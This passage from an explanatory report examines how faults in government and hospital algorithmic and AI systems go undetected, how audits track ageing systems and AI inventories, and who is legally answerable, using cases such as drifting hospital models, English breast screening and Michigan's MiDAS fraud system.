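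The researchers recruited through a professional association's mailing list, and officers with a fault to report may have been more willing to reply. The survey therefore can't show what share of all hospitals have these faults. It may also undercount missing alerts, since most of the officers relied on users to report faults, and users tend not to report missing alerts.

Other organisations have found similar problems since. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (2022), Wright, Nelson and colleagues described nine more faults from several healthcare providers, including alerts that failed to appear when they should have. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) notes that the same patterns tend to recur across organisations.

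### Drift in AI systems that nobody changed

An AI model can also become less reliable without a single event like the change of a drug code. Drift is the gradual loss of fit between an unchanged model and the cases it receives. The cases may change, for example if more people with irregular shifts apply to the city for benefits. The right answer for the same case may also change, as it did when the council raised the earnings limit. Researchers often call the first data drift and the second concept drift.

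Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, during which nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds. The study measured ranking accuracy and calibration. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who falls ill than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match actual outcomes, so about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk should fall ill. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low.

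| What the system predicted | Ranking accuracy before launch | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| An outpatient's diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

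The intensive-care model's predicted risks were already inaccurate during its first six months, but a hospital that tracked only ranking accuracy would have seen almost no change. These errors matter when staff act on a fixed risk threshold, because the wrong number of patients will cross it.

Changes in the patients' age and sex explained little of the decline. It was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as a blood result that had not reached the record when the model ran, and the model still produced a score in these cases. A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, but it has to wait for outcomes, which in Kopanitsa's study took one to three days for the intensive-care model and two to eight weeks for the diagnostic one.

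These are associations in four systems at one organisation, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Part of the decline could even come from the model working well. If doctors treat a patient because the model warned them, and the patient recovers without intensive care, the warning counts as a wrong prediction. The problem is worse for benefit decisions, because if the city wrongly refuses a family that never appeals, its records will show a correct refusal indefinitely.

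### How many hospitals and agencies monitor their AI

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report that they check it after launch, but many don't check all of it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US government brief from September 2025, analyses a 2024 survey that about half of hospitals answered. Among those using predictive AI, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% had checked all or most of them. Another 18% did not know. The question covered both "evaluation" and "monitoring", so a hospital that checked its models once could presumably answer yes.

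In the same survey, 74% of these hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating their AI, and a quarter named four. Several bodies may check each model, or each may expect another to do it. Using data from the same survey, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large jump in one year may partly reflect a change in how hospitals answered. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who built its model will lose time finding someone to repair it.

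Federal agencies have provided even less evidence of monitoring. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 "high-impact" uses in the agencies' 2025 inventories, meaning that AI output is the principal basis for a decision. More than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, impact assessment, monitoring or appeals. An agency may monitor a system without reporting it, so this figure measures disclosure more than practice. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a finished impact assessment, and that the bureau was still working on continuous monitoring ahead of an April 2026 deadline.

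These surveys show how many organisations have some way of noticing an AI failure, but none measured how long failures last. The monitoring may also be very limited. In radiology, it often depends on informal comments from users, occasional audits and reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study.

### English breast screening

People can only say how long a system has been failing once they have decided what it should have done. On 2 May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then the British health secretary, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women in England had not been invited to their final breast screening. The failure had supposedly lasted from 2009 until early 2018, and officials had told him a computer algorithm was to blame. The government cut the estimate to 195,565 in June and later to about 122,000, and offered all of those women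 another screening. In December the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that the software had broadly worked as its designers intended.

Screening units invite women in batches every three years, according to their year of birth. A woman normally receives her first invitation in the year she turns 50, 51 or 52 and her last in the year she turns 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013, officials wrote a specification under which units would keep inviting women "until they reach the age of 71". A woman screened at 67 would then be due another screening at 70, but the software had never worked that way, and nobody checked the specification against it. The Review found no ministerial decision to change the policy and no instruction to the units, and none of the three national bodies involved could explain how the specification was approved.

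The length of the failure therefore depends on which standard is applied. Officials counted women back to 2009, which made it nine years. But the specification took effect only in 2014, so it can't have entitled anyone to a screening before then. Counting from 2014 shortens the failure to about four years and excludes around half of the women officials had included because of the specification. If the programme's long-standing practice was the right standard, most of the supposed failure never happened. The Review called this a matter of debate, but thought women were more likely to have relied on their invitation letters than on the specification. The letters said that automatic invitations would stop at about 70.

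The Review did find a smaller failure that was real under any standard. About 5,000 women had missed a final screening over nine years, mainly because staff made mistakes when entering details by hand or because units fell behind schedule. A program that assigned women to a research trial also wrongly excluded a small number aged 69 or 70. The total averages about seven women a year at each of the 78 units. The programme's routine figures measured the share of eligible women who had been screened, so they were unlikely to reveal so few missed screenings. Until 2016 there was no national view of the data. The English announcement prompted Scotland to audit its own programme, and the audit found that 1,762 women had missed their final invitation because of delays.

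People had raised questions about the software long before the announcement. In 2009 the company that then maintained it questioned a date that the trial program used to calculate women's ages. The government's product owner told the company to keep using that date, although units were known to enter it differently. In March 2017 a unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software used only a woman's year of birth and asked Hitachi, which by then maintained the software, to use the full date. Hitachi confirmed that the program was following its original design.

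Hitachi's answer was correct, but it did not settle whether the design matched the specification. Different organisations ran the programme's three linked computer systems, and the programme had no senior responsible owner to make sure they worked together. Public Health England, the agency responsible for checking the programme's quality, declared an incident in January 2018 after finding anomalies in national data, and told ministers two months later. In the meantime, the trial's researchers and one of the agency's own quality specialists explained how the software really worked, but the agency did not fully consider their advice. If one person had been responsible for the whole programme, many women might not have received a frightening letter.

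### From detection to repair

The harm from a fault continues after somebody notices it. That person has to find someone with the authority to act, who must then repair the system or stop it. If a fault harms the same number of people each week, the total is:

people harmed = people harmed per week × (weeks to detect + weeks to find an owner + weeks to fix)

Suppose the city lets its model refuse applications outright, and a fault makes it refuse 20 eligible families a week. Nobody notices for 26 weeks. Staff then spend six weeks finding someone who can change the model, and the repair takes another four. Over those 36 weeks, the city wrongly refuses 20 × 36 = 720 families. If a named owner had checked the results, noticed the fault after two weeks and started the same four-week repair immediately, the city would have wrongly refused 20 × 6 = 120.

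| What the city has | Weeks to detect | Weeks to find an owner | Weeks to fix | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither checks nor an owner | 26 | 6 | 4 | 720 |
| An owner but no checks | 26 | 0 | 4 | 600 |
| Checks but no owner | 2 | 6 | 4 | 240 |
| Checks and an owner | 2 | 0 | 4 | 120 |
| Checks and an owner who stops the refusals at once | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

In the last row, the repair still takes four weeks, but staff decide applications by hand until it is ready. Checks make the biggest difference in this example because detection takes most of the 36 weeks. With checks in place, finding an owner takes half of the remaining 12 weeks.

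At Brigham, the fault in the thyroid alert took 39 months to detect and a day to fix. Doctors reported the fault in the anti-clotting alert almost immediately, but the teams needed several weeks to trace it to a service outside the alert system and fix it.

The formula also assumes that a fault does the same harm every week, but the thyroid fault began harmlessly and grew. If the number of people harmed each week rises steadily from zero, the total grows roughly with the square of the delay, so halving the delay prevents about three-quarters of the harm.

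### Output-count alarms

The simplest way to detect a failure sooner is to count a system's outputs and alert someone when the number looks wrong. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic does this for 17 medical-imaging algorithms it developed. Staff receive a weekly email showing how many times each algorithm has run. Before the clinic began monitoring in earnest in 2024, its radiologists often had to report that results were missing.

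The weekly counts for two algorithms had dropped to zero. One maps nerve pathways in the brain. A label on the scans had changed, so the clinic's routing software no longer recognised them. IT staff ran the algorithm on request until they had corrected the routing rules. The other algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. A change to the clinic's systems had cut off its images. When the team asked the doctors' representative, they learned that another model was available, so they formally retired the old one.

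A similar alarm would probably have caught the failure of the Brigham lead alert within days, since about 208 alerts a day went missing. The thyroid alert's failure would have been much harder to catch, because the decline was gradual and the alert still fired at about 71% of the expected rate over the whole faulty period. An alarm that compared each week with the one before would probably have missed it. A comparison with a long-term forecast might have worked, but not in the first year, when no alerts were missing.

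Counts are also less informative for systems that people rarely use. One of the Mayo algorithms runs about 8,158 times a week, so a count of zero would mean a fault. Another averages three runs a week. If those runs come at random, about one week in 20 will have none, and an alarm triggered by a count of zero will go off two or three times a year when nothing is wrong.

A count also can't show whether the outputs are right, so it wouldn't reveal that a replacement model flags as many families as the old one but not the same families. An alarm is useless if it goes to someone who has left, as is a notice of a model's retirement.

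### Test cases with known answers

Staff can also test a system with invented cases whose correct answers they already know. The thyroid alert, for example, should appear for a fictitious patient who has taken amiodarone for two years without a thyroid test. Wright and colleagues recommend running such tests in the live system after every change to the alerts and every major upgrade, including tests of rules that nobody meant to change. Doing so would have exposed the accidental edit to the lead alert.

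A test can miss a failure if it uses outdated data or skips the step that fails. If the hospital had created its fictitious amiodarone patient before November 2009, the record would probably have kept the old drug code, and the test would have kept passing for years. If Mayo staff had sent a sample scan straight to the nerve-pathway algorithm, it would have worked even while real scans were failing to reach it.

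Someone also has to keep the expected answers up to date. When the council raises the earnings limit, a test family just above the old limit should move from "review" to "pay". If nobody changes the expected answer, the outdated model will pass its test every night. Writing the answers down can also be useful in itself. In 2013, writing a single test case for a woman last screened at 67 would have forced officials in England to decide whether she was due another screening at 70.

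Test cases can't detect changes in the people who apply, because an unchanged model will normally produce the same result for the same invented family however much real families have changed. Staff need to examine real cases instead, for example by tracking the share of missing inputs, as in Kopanitsa's study, or by checking a random sample of decisions by hand.

Checking a sample of an AI system's output becomes more important when no person works alongside it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper on British radiology, points out that hospitals usually find mistakes by comparing different readings of the same image. If AI alone reports an X-ray as normal, there is no second reading to compare. The paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of these images.

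The radiologists need a larger sample to find rarer errors. If one in every 100 "normal" reports is wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. For an error that affects one report in 1,000, they would need to re-read about 3,000 images to have the same 95% chance, which might take a small hospital months.

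## What do audits of ageing government systems show, and does it apply to AI?

An organisation can check its systems for failures only if it knows which systems it has and pays someone to look after them. Government auditors have checked for both for decades, mostly in legacy systems, which are old systems still in use but hard to support, change or secure. Their audits of AI are more recent and rely largely on agencies' own lists of their systems.

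### The 2025 audit of US federal systems

GAO asked 24 federal agencies to name the three legacy systems each most needed to modernise, and they submitted 69 in all. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), the auditors then scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support, programming languages, security risk and running costs. They selected the 11 highest-scoring systems but withheld their names to avoid giving attackers a list of targets.

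| Agency | Age in years | Hardware and software supported | Plan for the old system | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Partial | 2031 |
| Commerce | 30 | Unknown | Partial | Not fully set |
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan | No plan |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No plan | No plan |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Partial | Not fully set |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | Full | September 2026 |
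| Interior | 23 | No | Full | August 2027 |
| Transportation | 31 | No | Partial | 2030 |
| Treasury, first system | 59 | Yes | None | Not fully set |
| Treasury, second system | 51 | Yes | Partial | Not fully set |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | Full | December 2028 |

Eight of the systems used outdated programming languages, seven had known security weaknesses, and four had unsupported hardware or software. The Environmental Protection Agency can't repair its system's weaknesses without replacing the system. At the Commerce Department, three bureaus, including the Census Bureau, manage their own hardware for one shared system, and officials did not know what hardware the Census Bureau was running.

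GAO expects a modernisation plan to cover the milestones, the work and what will happen to the old system, but only three plans fully did so. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the audit, explains in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that an agency without a way to turn off the old system may end up maintaining both the old system and its replacement. Agencies had nevertheless started work on seven of the systems that lacked a complete plan. The Defense Department had no documented plan for one of these.

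All three complete plans were for systems that had already lost support, and none of the six supported systems had one. Eleven systems are too few to establish a pattern, but losing support may force an agency to make a decision it would otherwise postpone. CGI, a contractor that works on modernization projects, argues in *Modernizing federal enterprise* that officials have good reason to wait, because a failed replacement is far more visible than another year of keeping the old system going.

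### Progress since 2019

GAO (2019) had chosen 10 systems from 65 in a similar review. By February 2025, agencies had modernised three of them. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. FedScoop reported that the Department of Health and Human Services gave a date about ten years away. The 2019 review had also identified four of the 11 systems on the newer list.

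GAO had asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, to make agencies identify the systems they needed to modernise. OMB drafted guidance around 2016 but never finalised it, so in 2025 GAO suggested that Congress require modernisation plans by law. Congress had not done so by February 2026. The proposed Legacy IT Reduction Act would require agencies to list their legacy systems, but a list alone would not fund replacements.

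GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Eleven had saved a combined $13.5 million, and 24 were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion. Agencies' own ratings may not show which projects are in trouble. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (October 2026) concludes that selected agencies do not fully consider risks when they rate their IT investments.

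### Britain's legacy systems

British departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Sixty-three had a red rating, meaning serious operational or security problems were likely and would do a lot of damage. Departments had no fully funded repair plan for 120 of the 228 systems (53%).

The government knew less about its legacy systems than about its newer ones. Its security assurance scheme, GovAssure, sent independent reviewers to check 58 critical systems in its first year. The officials who ran the scheme left out legacy systems because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. The government relied instead on departments' own risk assessments of those systems, which were less detailed.

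A later assessment covered 319 central government systems as of January 2025, and nearly a quarter had a red rating. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* describes the source of these figures, a report by the think tank Re:State with support from a data-centre company. If the two assessments cover the same kind of system, the red share fell slightly from 28% while the number of red systems rose, possibly because departments became better at finding their old systems.

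Both totals are probably incomplete, because about 15% of public bodies could not give an accurate picture of their own legacy technology. Bodies also differ in what they count as one system. One London hospital trust identified 371 legacy systems of its own, more than the assessment found in all of central government. The funding figures are easier to interpret than these counts. Of the high-risk systems, 28% had no money for repairs.

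### What these audits can't show about ownership

GAO chose its 11 systems from 69 that agencies had already picked as their most urgent, so the share that lacked support, four of 11, can't be generalized to all federal systems.

This method is also poor at finding orphaned systems, because an agency can nominate a system only if somebody there knows about it and can answer questions about its age, support and cost. The Treasury's 59-year-old system probably has an owner who worries about it. Nobody at the hypothetical city remembers its screening model, so it would never have reached the list. Orphaned systems are more likely to be in the British bodies that can't describe their own systems.

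The attributes that GAO names publicly cover a system's age, support, security and cost, but not whether it has an owner. Loss of support is still useful indirect evidence, because an agency with no vendor and no skilled staff may have to answer for a system it cannot change.

### Dutch audits of algorithms and AI

The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to measuring ownership in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms at nine organisations and checked them against a set of basic requirements, which it had to develop itself because the government had none.

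The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that six of the audited organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The agency that awards housing benefits was among those with inadequate controls. An organisation that can't list who has access can't tell whether a former analyst still has it, or whether any remaining staff do.

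In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations for an inventory of their AI and interviewed 11 of them in depth. Its report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counts 433 systems that these organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 167 systems were experimental and 120 were in regular use. Some of the other 146 had presumably stopped running.

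Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the public register of algorithms, but DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) notes that organisations do not have to register every AI system. However, the auditors found an incentive to classify systems as low risk, which makes an exemption for low-risk systems less reassuring.

The register had grown to 675 entries by 1 January 2025, according to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, which also says that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. The register also covers algorithms that are not AI, so its growth does not show how far the 5% has risen. In August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that progress in registering AI was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025).

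### The US inventory of federal AI

US agencies outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community must list their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%; the two articles use different totals for 2024. Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development.

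It is hard to tell how many of the listed systems are running. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the totals from the government's data file, gives 1,479 uses that agencies have not yet deployed, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. The remaining 338 of the 3,611 entries have no stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 1,818 deployed or piloted uses, which equals AI Analytics' pilots, deployed uses and entries without a stage combined. About one entry in 11 therefore counts as running in one tally and as unknown in the other.

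Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency marks an AI use as retired if it was in the previous year's inventory and the agency has since stopped developing or using it. The 314 retired entries, about 9% of the inventory, therefore don't cover every AI system that agencies have switched off, and they can include projects that were never used on real cases. An entry may drop off the list after one year as retired.

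Outsiders need stable identification numbers to follow systems from year to year, and some agencies don't maintain them. Brookings instead matched entries by agency and name and found more than 1,000 pairs between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. The 2024 inventory had roughly 2,100 entries, and many of the unmatched systems may have ended, changed names or dropped out for some other reason.

The inventory form has fields for the vendor's name, the date the system started operating and an email address, but none for a named owner, the contract's end date or a planned retirement date. In the public version, agencies may replace the email address with one for general inquiries. A reader of the city's entry in such an inventory could learn who had sold the model, but not whether the support contract was still in force or who could switch the model off.

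AI Analytics also finds that, for each of eight safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals, agencies gave no answer in about 71% of the 445 high-impact entries. They reported established monitoring in 40 entries and monitoring in progress in 87, but an established appeal process in only 16. A blank does not mean that the safeguard is missing, and OMB requires answers only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

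### When the people who keep the records leave

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) assigns its AI uses to "use case owners", leaders in its business units who are responsible for how the AI operates and what it achieves. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS published in March, shows that staff losses weakened this arrangement.

In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active AI uses. GAO found at least one fault in 62 inventory entries, and nearly 10% of the uses had no stated status or stage. The team that kept the inventory had lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, and had suspended its quality reviews. Officials told GAO that remaining staff might struggle to tell which projects were active, paused or cancelled, because so many colleagues had left at short notice.

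The officials named as a system's owners did not always control its contract. For example, the IRS cancelled the contract for one of its translation tools, and the officials responsible for the tool said nobody had consulted them. This is close to what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility.

The inventory also omitted AI that the agency had bought without recognising it. ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, used AI in its service, but IRS officials said they had not known this. Several AI tools for building criminal cases were also missing. As of May 2025, procurement staff had tried some keyword searches but had not reviewed all of the agency's contracts for AI, so other AI could be missing too. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations and clarified its policy on contracted AI in February 2026.

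A second GAO report titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, found that the Small Business Administration had released its first AI inventory only that March, although the requirement had been taking shape since 2020. Officials could not determine why there had been no earlier inventories, and cited missing documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. The agency had paused nearly all its AI use in March 2025, so incomplete records probably did little harm after that.

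### What carries over to AI

Ageing government systems and AI systems both depend heavily on outside suppliers. Walsh describes agencies that can no longer get spare parts for old equipment because the manufacturers have gone out of business. For AI, Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies described the development. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *ICT and open data* reports a January 2025 finding that the Dutch government had moved to cloud services without thoroughly considering the risks. An agency that adopts a hosted AI service in the same way may not discover how much it depends on the vendor until the vendor leaves.

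Agencies can also lose the skills to maintain AI systems, and faster than they lost them for older systems. The Treasury's two systems on GAO's list use COBOL and assembly language, and the number of people who can maintain such code has been falling for decades. In about five months, the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, and an indefinite hiring freeze kept it from replacing them.

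Staff losses can also reduce the data available to retrain AI. IRS officials warned that with fewer auditors the agency would complete fewer audits, and so have less data for retraining its models when tax law changes. Someone maintaining an old COBOL program needs to know the new law but doesn't need thousands of recent audit results.

The budget problem is perhaps the closest match to AI. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) reports that about 80% of federal IT spending goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. At the British environment department, maintaining ageing systems took 76% of technology spending, according to the National Audit Office. This leaves agencies little money to replace or retire systems. The IRS's estimate of its AI spending left out ongoing maintenance and some staff costs. An agency that doesn't count the cost of maintaining a model is unlikely to have budgeted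 for retiring it.

### Where AI systems differ

An old tax program can keep calculating correctly for 50 years if its hardware still runs and programmers update it when the law changes, but an AI model can become less accurate even if its code and the law stay the same. GAO's scoring was not designed to detect this, so a two-year-old model with a solvent vendor, current security patches and modern code would score as healthy even if its decisions had been getting worse for months. To find neglected AI, auditors therefore need to check its results as well as its support.

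AI systems are also much younger than the systems in the legacy audits. The IRS started 84 of its 126 active AI uses between June 2022 and June 2025, and only two date back as far as 2008. The audits of 50-year-old software can show how agencies put off replacing software that still works, but many AI systems may never stay in use that long.

Hosted models can disappear suddenly, while old government computers often outlive the companies that made them. Government Executive counted 25 mentions of Claude in the 2025 inventory. Agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026, and a month later the president ordered them to stop using Claude. For hosted models, recent vendor failures and model withdrawals are a better guide than the legacy audits.

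AI tools now make old code easier to understand and replace, which is the strongest reason to expect a different future. The IRS has developed tools that read its legacy code, describe what it does and draft a modern version. One of them works on the Business Master File, a core IRS system written in a language about 60 years old. The agency expected such tools to reduce its need for specialists in old languages and to bring modernisation forward, possibly by years. If the agency is right, the shortage of COBOL programmers will matter much less than the audits suggest.

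These tools help less with an orphaned AI model. A COBOL program contains rules that a person or another program can read, but reading the numbers inside the city's screening model does not reveal why irregular earnings raise a family's score. The city could have AI agents build a new model fairly cheaply if it still had suitable data, but somebody would have to decide what the new model should do and check its results.

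The IRS's experience shows that cheaper engineering does not guarantee that a project will continue. By September 2025 the agency had retired two similar tools for modernising old code. The Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that the IRS had paused the work to reassess it and that he preferred commercial products, so the tools may not have failed. He wanted a new tool but had not asked the IRS team that kept the AI inventory whether the agency already had something similar. Even after an agency translates an old program, it still has to shut down the original. GAO found no complete plan for this step in eight of its 11 systems.

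## Who is legally answerable once the vendor or team has gone?

An agency that has lost its vendor and its skilled staff still owes legal duties to the people its system affects. These duties come from statutes, constitutions and the general law of negligence, so they don't end with the vendor's contract. This is why the deployer is commonly seen as answerable by default. That view is mostly right about who owes the duty, but much less reliable about who will pay.

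### Why the duty stays with the deployer

A law requires the hypothetical city to pay a housing benefit. That law entitles the bus driver to a decision on her application and does not mention the company that wrote the screening model. If the company closes, her rights against the city do not change.

Organisations that use AI systems also keep their duties to patients and customers. A hospital owes its patients reasonable care whatever software its doctors consult, and US law entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons from the lender, whoever built the scoring model. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave the customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

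A contract can still determine who ultimately pays. The vendor might have promised to reimburse the city for any claims the model caused. The bus driver could sue the city with or without that promise, and once the vendor is insolvent, the city may recover very little from it.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment-fraud system is a good test of this view because the agency and its main contractors were all still around to answer in court. The case therefore shows how well a deployer's liability works in fairly favourable conditions.

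Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2011 and opened it to claimants in October 2013, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. One contractor, CSG Government Solutions, managed the project, and another, FAST Enterprises, built the system from its own commercial software. MiDAS used fixed chains of rules, called logic trees, to look for fraud. Failing to return a questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

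Some accusations came from "income spreading", in which MiDAS took the wages an employer reported for a quarter and divided them evenly among its 13 weeks. A roofer might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and truthfully report no income for the other eight. Spreading would give her $500 in every week, so she would appear to have hidden $4,000. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling in the same case, describes such a mismatch as leading to an automatic finding of fraud, with no human involved.

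The agency put its notices in claimants' online accounts or mailed them to their last known addresses, and some came back as undeliverable. If nobody protested within 30 days, the finding became final, and the state could then deduct money from the person's wages or seize their tax refund. David Vela said that his notice went to the wrong address and that the state eventually claimed more than $25,000 from him, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022).

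The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned its director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. In November the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

### How many people MiDAS wrongly accused

Many accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. This figure comes from an early and partial review, which according to the Associated Press (2017) had covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The state finished a larger review in August 2017. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for people who had not appealed:

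| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

One person could have several cases, so these reversals are consistent with the usual estimate that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The agency reversed only the fraud findings. In most of these cases, it still believed that the person had been overpaid, but thought they had not intended to cheat. The agency was also reviewing its own work, which gave it some reason to keep the number of reversals down.

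Adding a human check may not make such a system safe. The investigators were wrong about fraud less often than the computer alone, but still in more than two cases out of five.

### The suit against the state

In September 2015 three men sued the agency in a Michigan court on behalf of everyone in their position. The agency had told one of them, Grant Bauserman, in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015. It then reviewed his evidence, declared its own findings "null and void" in September 2015 and returned the money.

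Michigan allowed only six months for such a claim against the state, and an appeals court dismissed the whole case as late. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court revived it in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, ruling that the six months began when the state took a person's property. Bauserman and Teddy Broe had sued in time, but the third man, Karl Williams, had not. The ruling also limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015.

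The state then argued that nobody could claim damages from it for this kind of wrong. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. Under *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), people can claim money for a violation of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy, because the men were challenging how the state had seized their property. Two of the three dissenting justices thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have applied an older test and refused damages in this case. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the court ruled in a separate opinion that governmental immunity was no defence to such claims.

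Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. MIRS, a Michigan political news service, reported in *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) that 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people filed claims. After legal fees and other costs, about $13.2 million remained for the claimants, an average of roughly $4,100 each. The lawyers said every claimant would receive more than the state had seized from them. Separately, the agency had been refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed.

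### The suit against officials and vendors

In a separate federal case, *Cahoo*, the plaintiffs sued 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors. They could not seek damages from the agency itself because the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1989, in another Michigan case, that a state is not a "person" under the main federal civil-rights statute. The trial judge refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected and dismissed the claims against most of the staff. That left four plaintiffs suing two supervisors and two vendors.

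The supervisors were Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy group. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted both qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The four plaintiffs had received notices and a right to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and the judges found no earlier case that clearly condemned such a procedure. They agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". Judge Alice Batchelder dissented, saying she would have let a jury decide and calling the two supervisors the masters of the whole programme.

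The vendors fared worse at first. FAST argued that MiDAS was not a person and that FAST had only followed the agency's instructions. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* rejected both arguments and found enough evidence against each vendor for a trial. The state had relied on CSG's expertise to write a tender that required the system to decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG had also recommended spreading income when better information was missing, though the agency did not adopt its suggestion of clearer questionnaires. FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and promised that it would comply with state and federal law.

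FAST could not use the agency's instructions as a good-faith defence, because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a computer program was not a representative. The duty belonged to the agency, in line with the deployer-by-default principle, but a vendor that helped the agency break the law could also be liable.

No jury decided whether the vendors were liable. The plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). They received $180,000 in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The state had agreed to pay about 110 times that amount. Both vendors denied fault, and FAST said the plaintiffs had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm.

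### Where a deployer's liability fails

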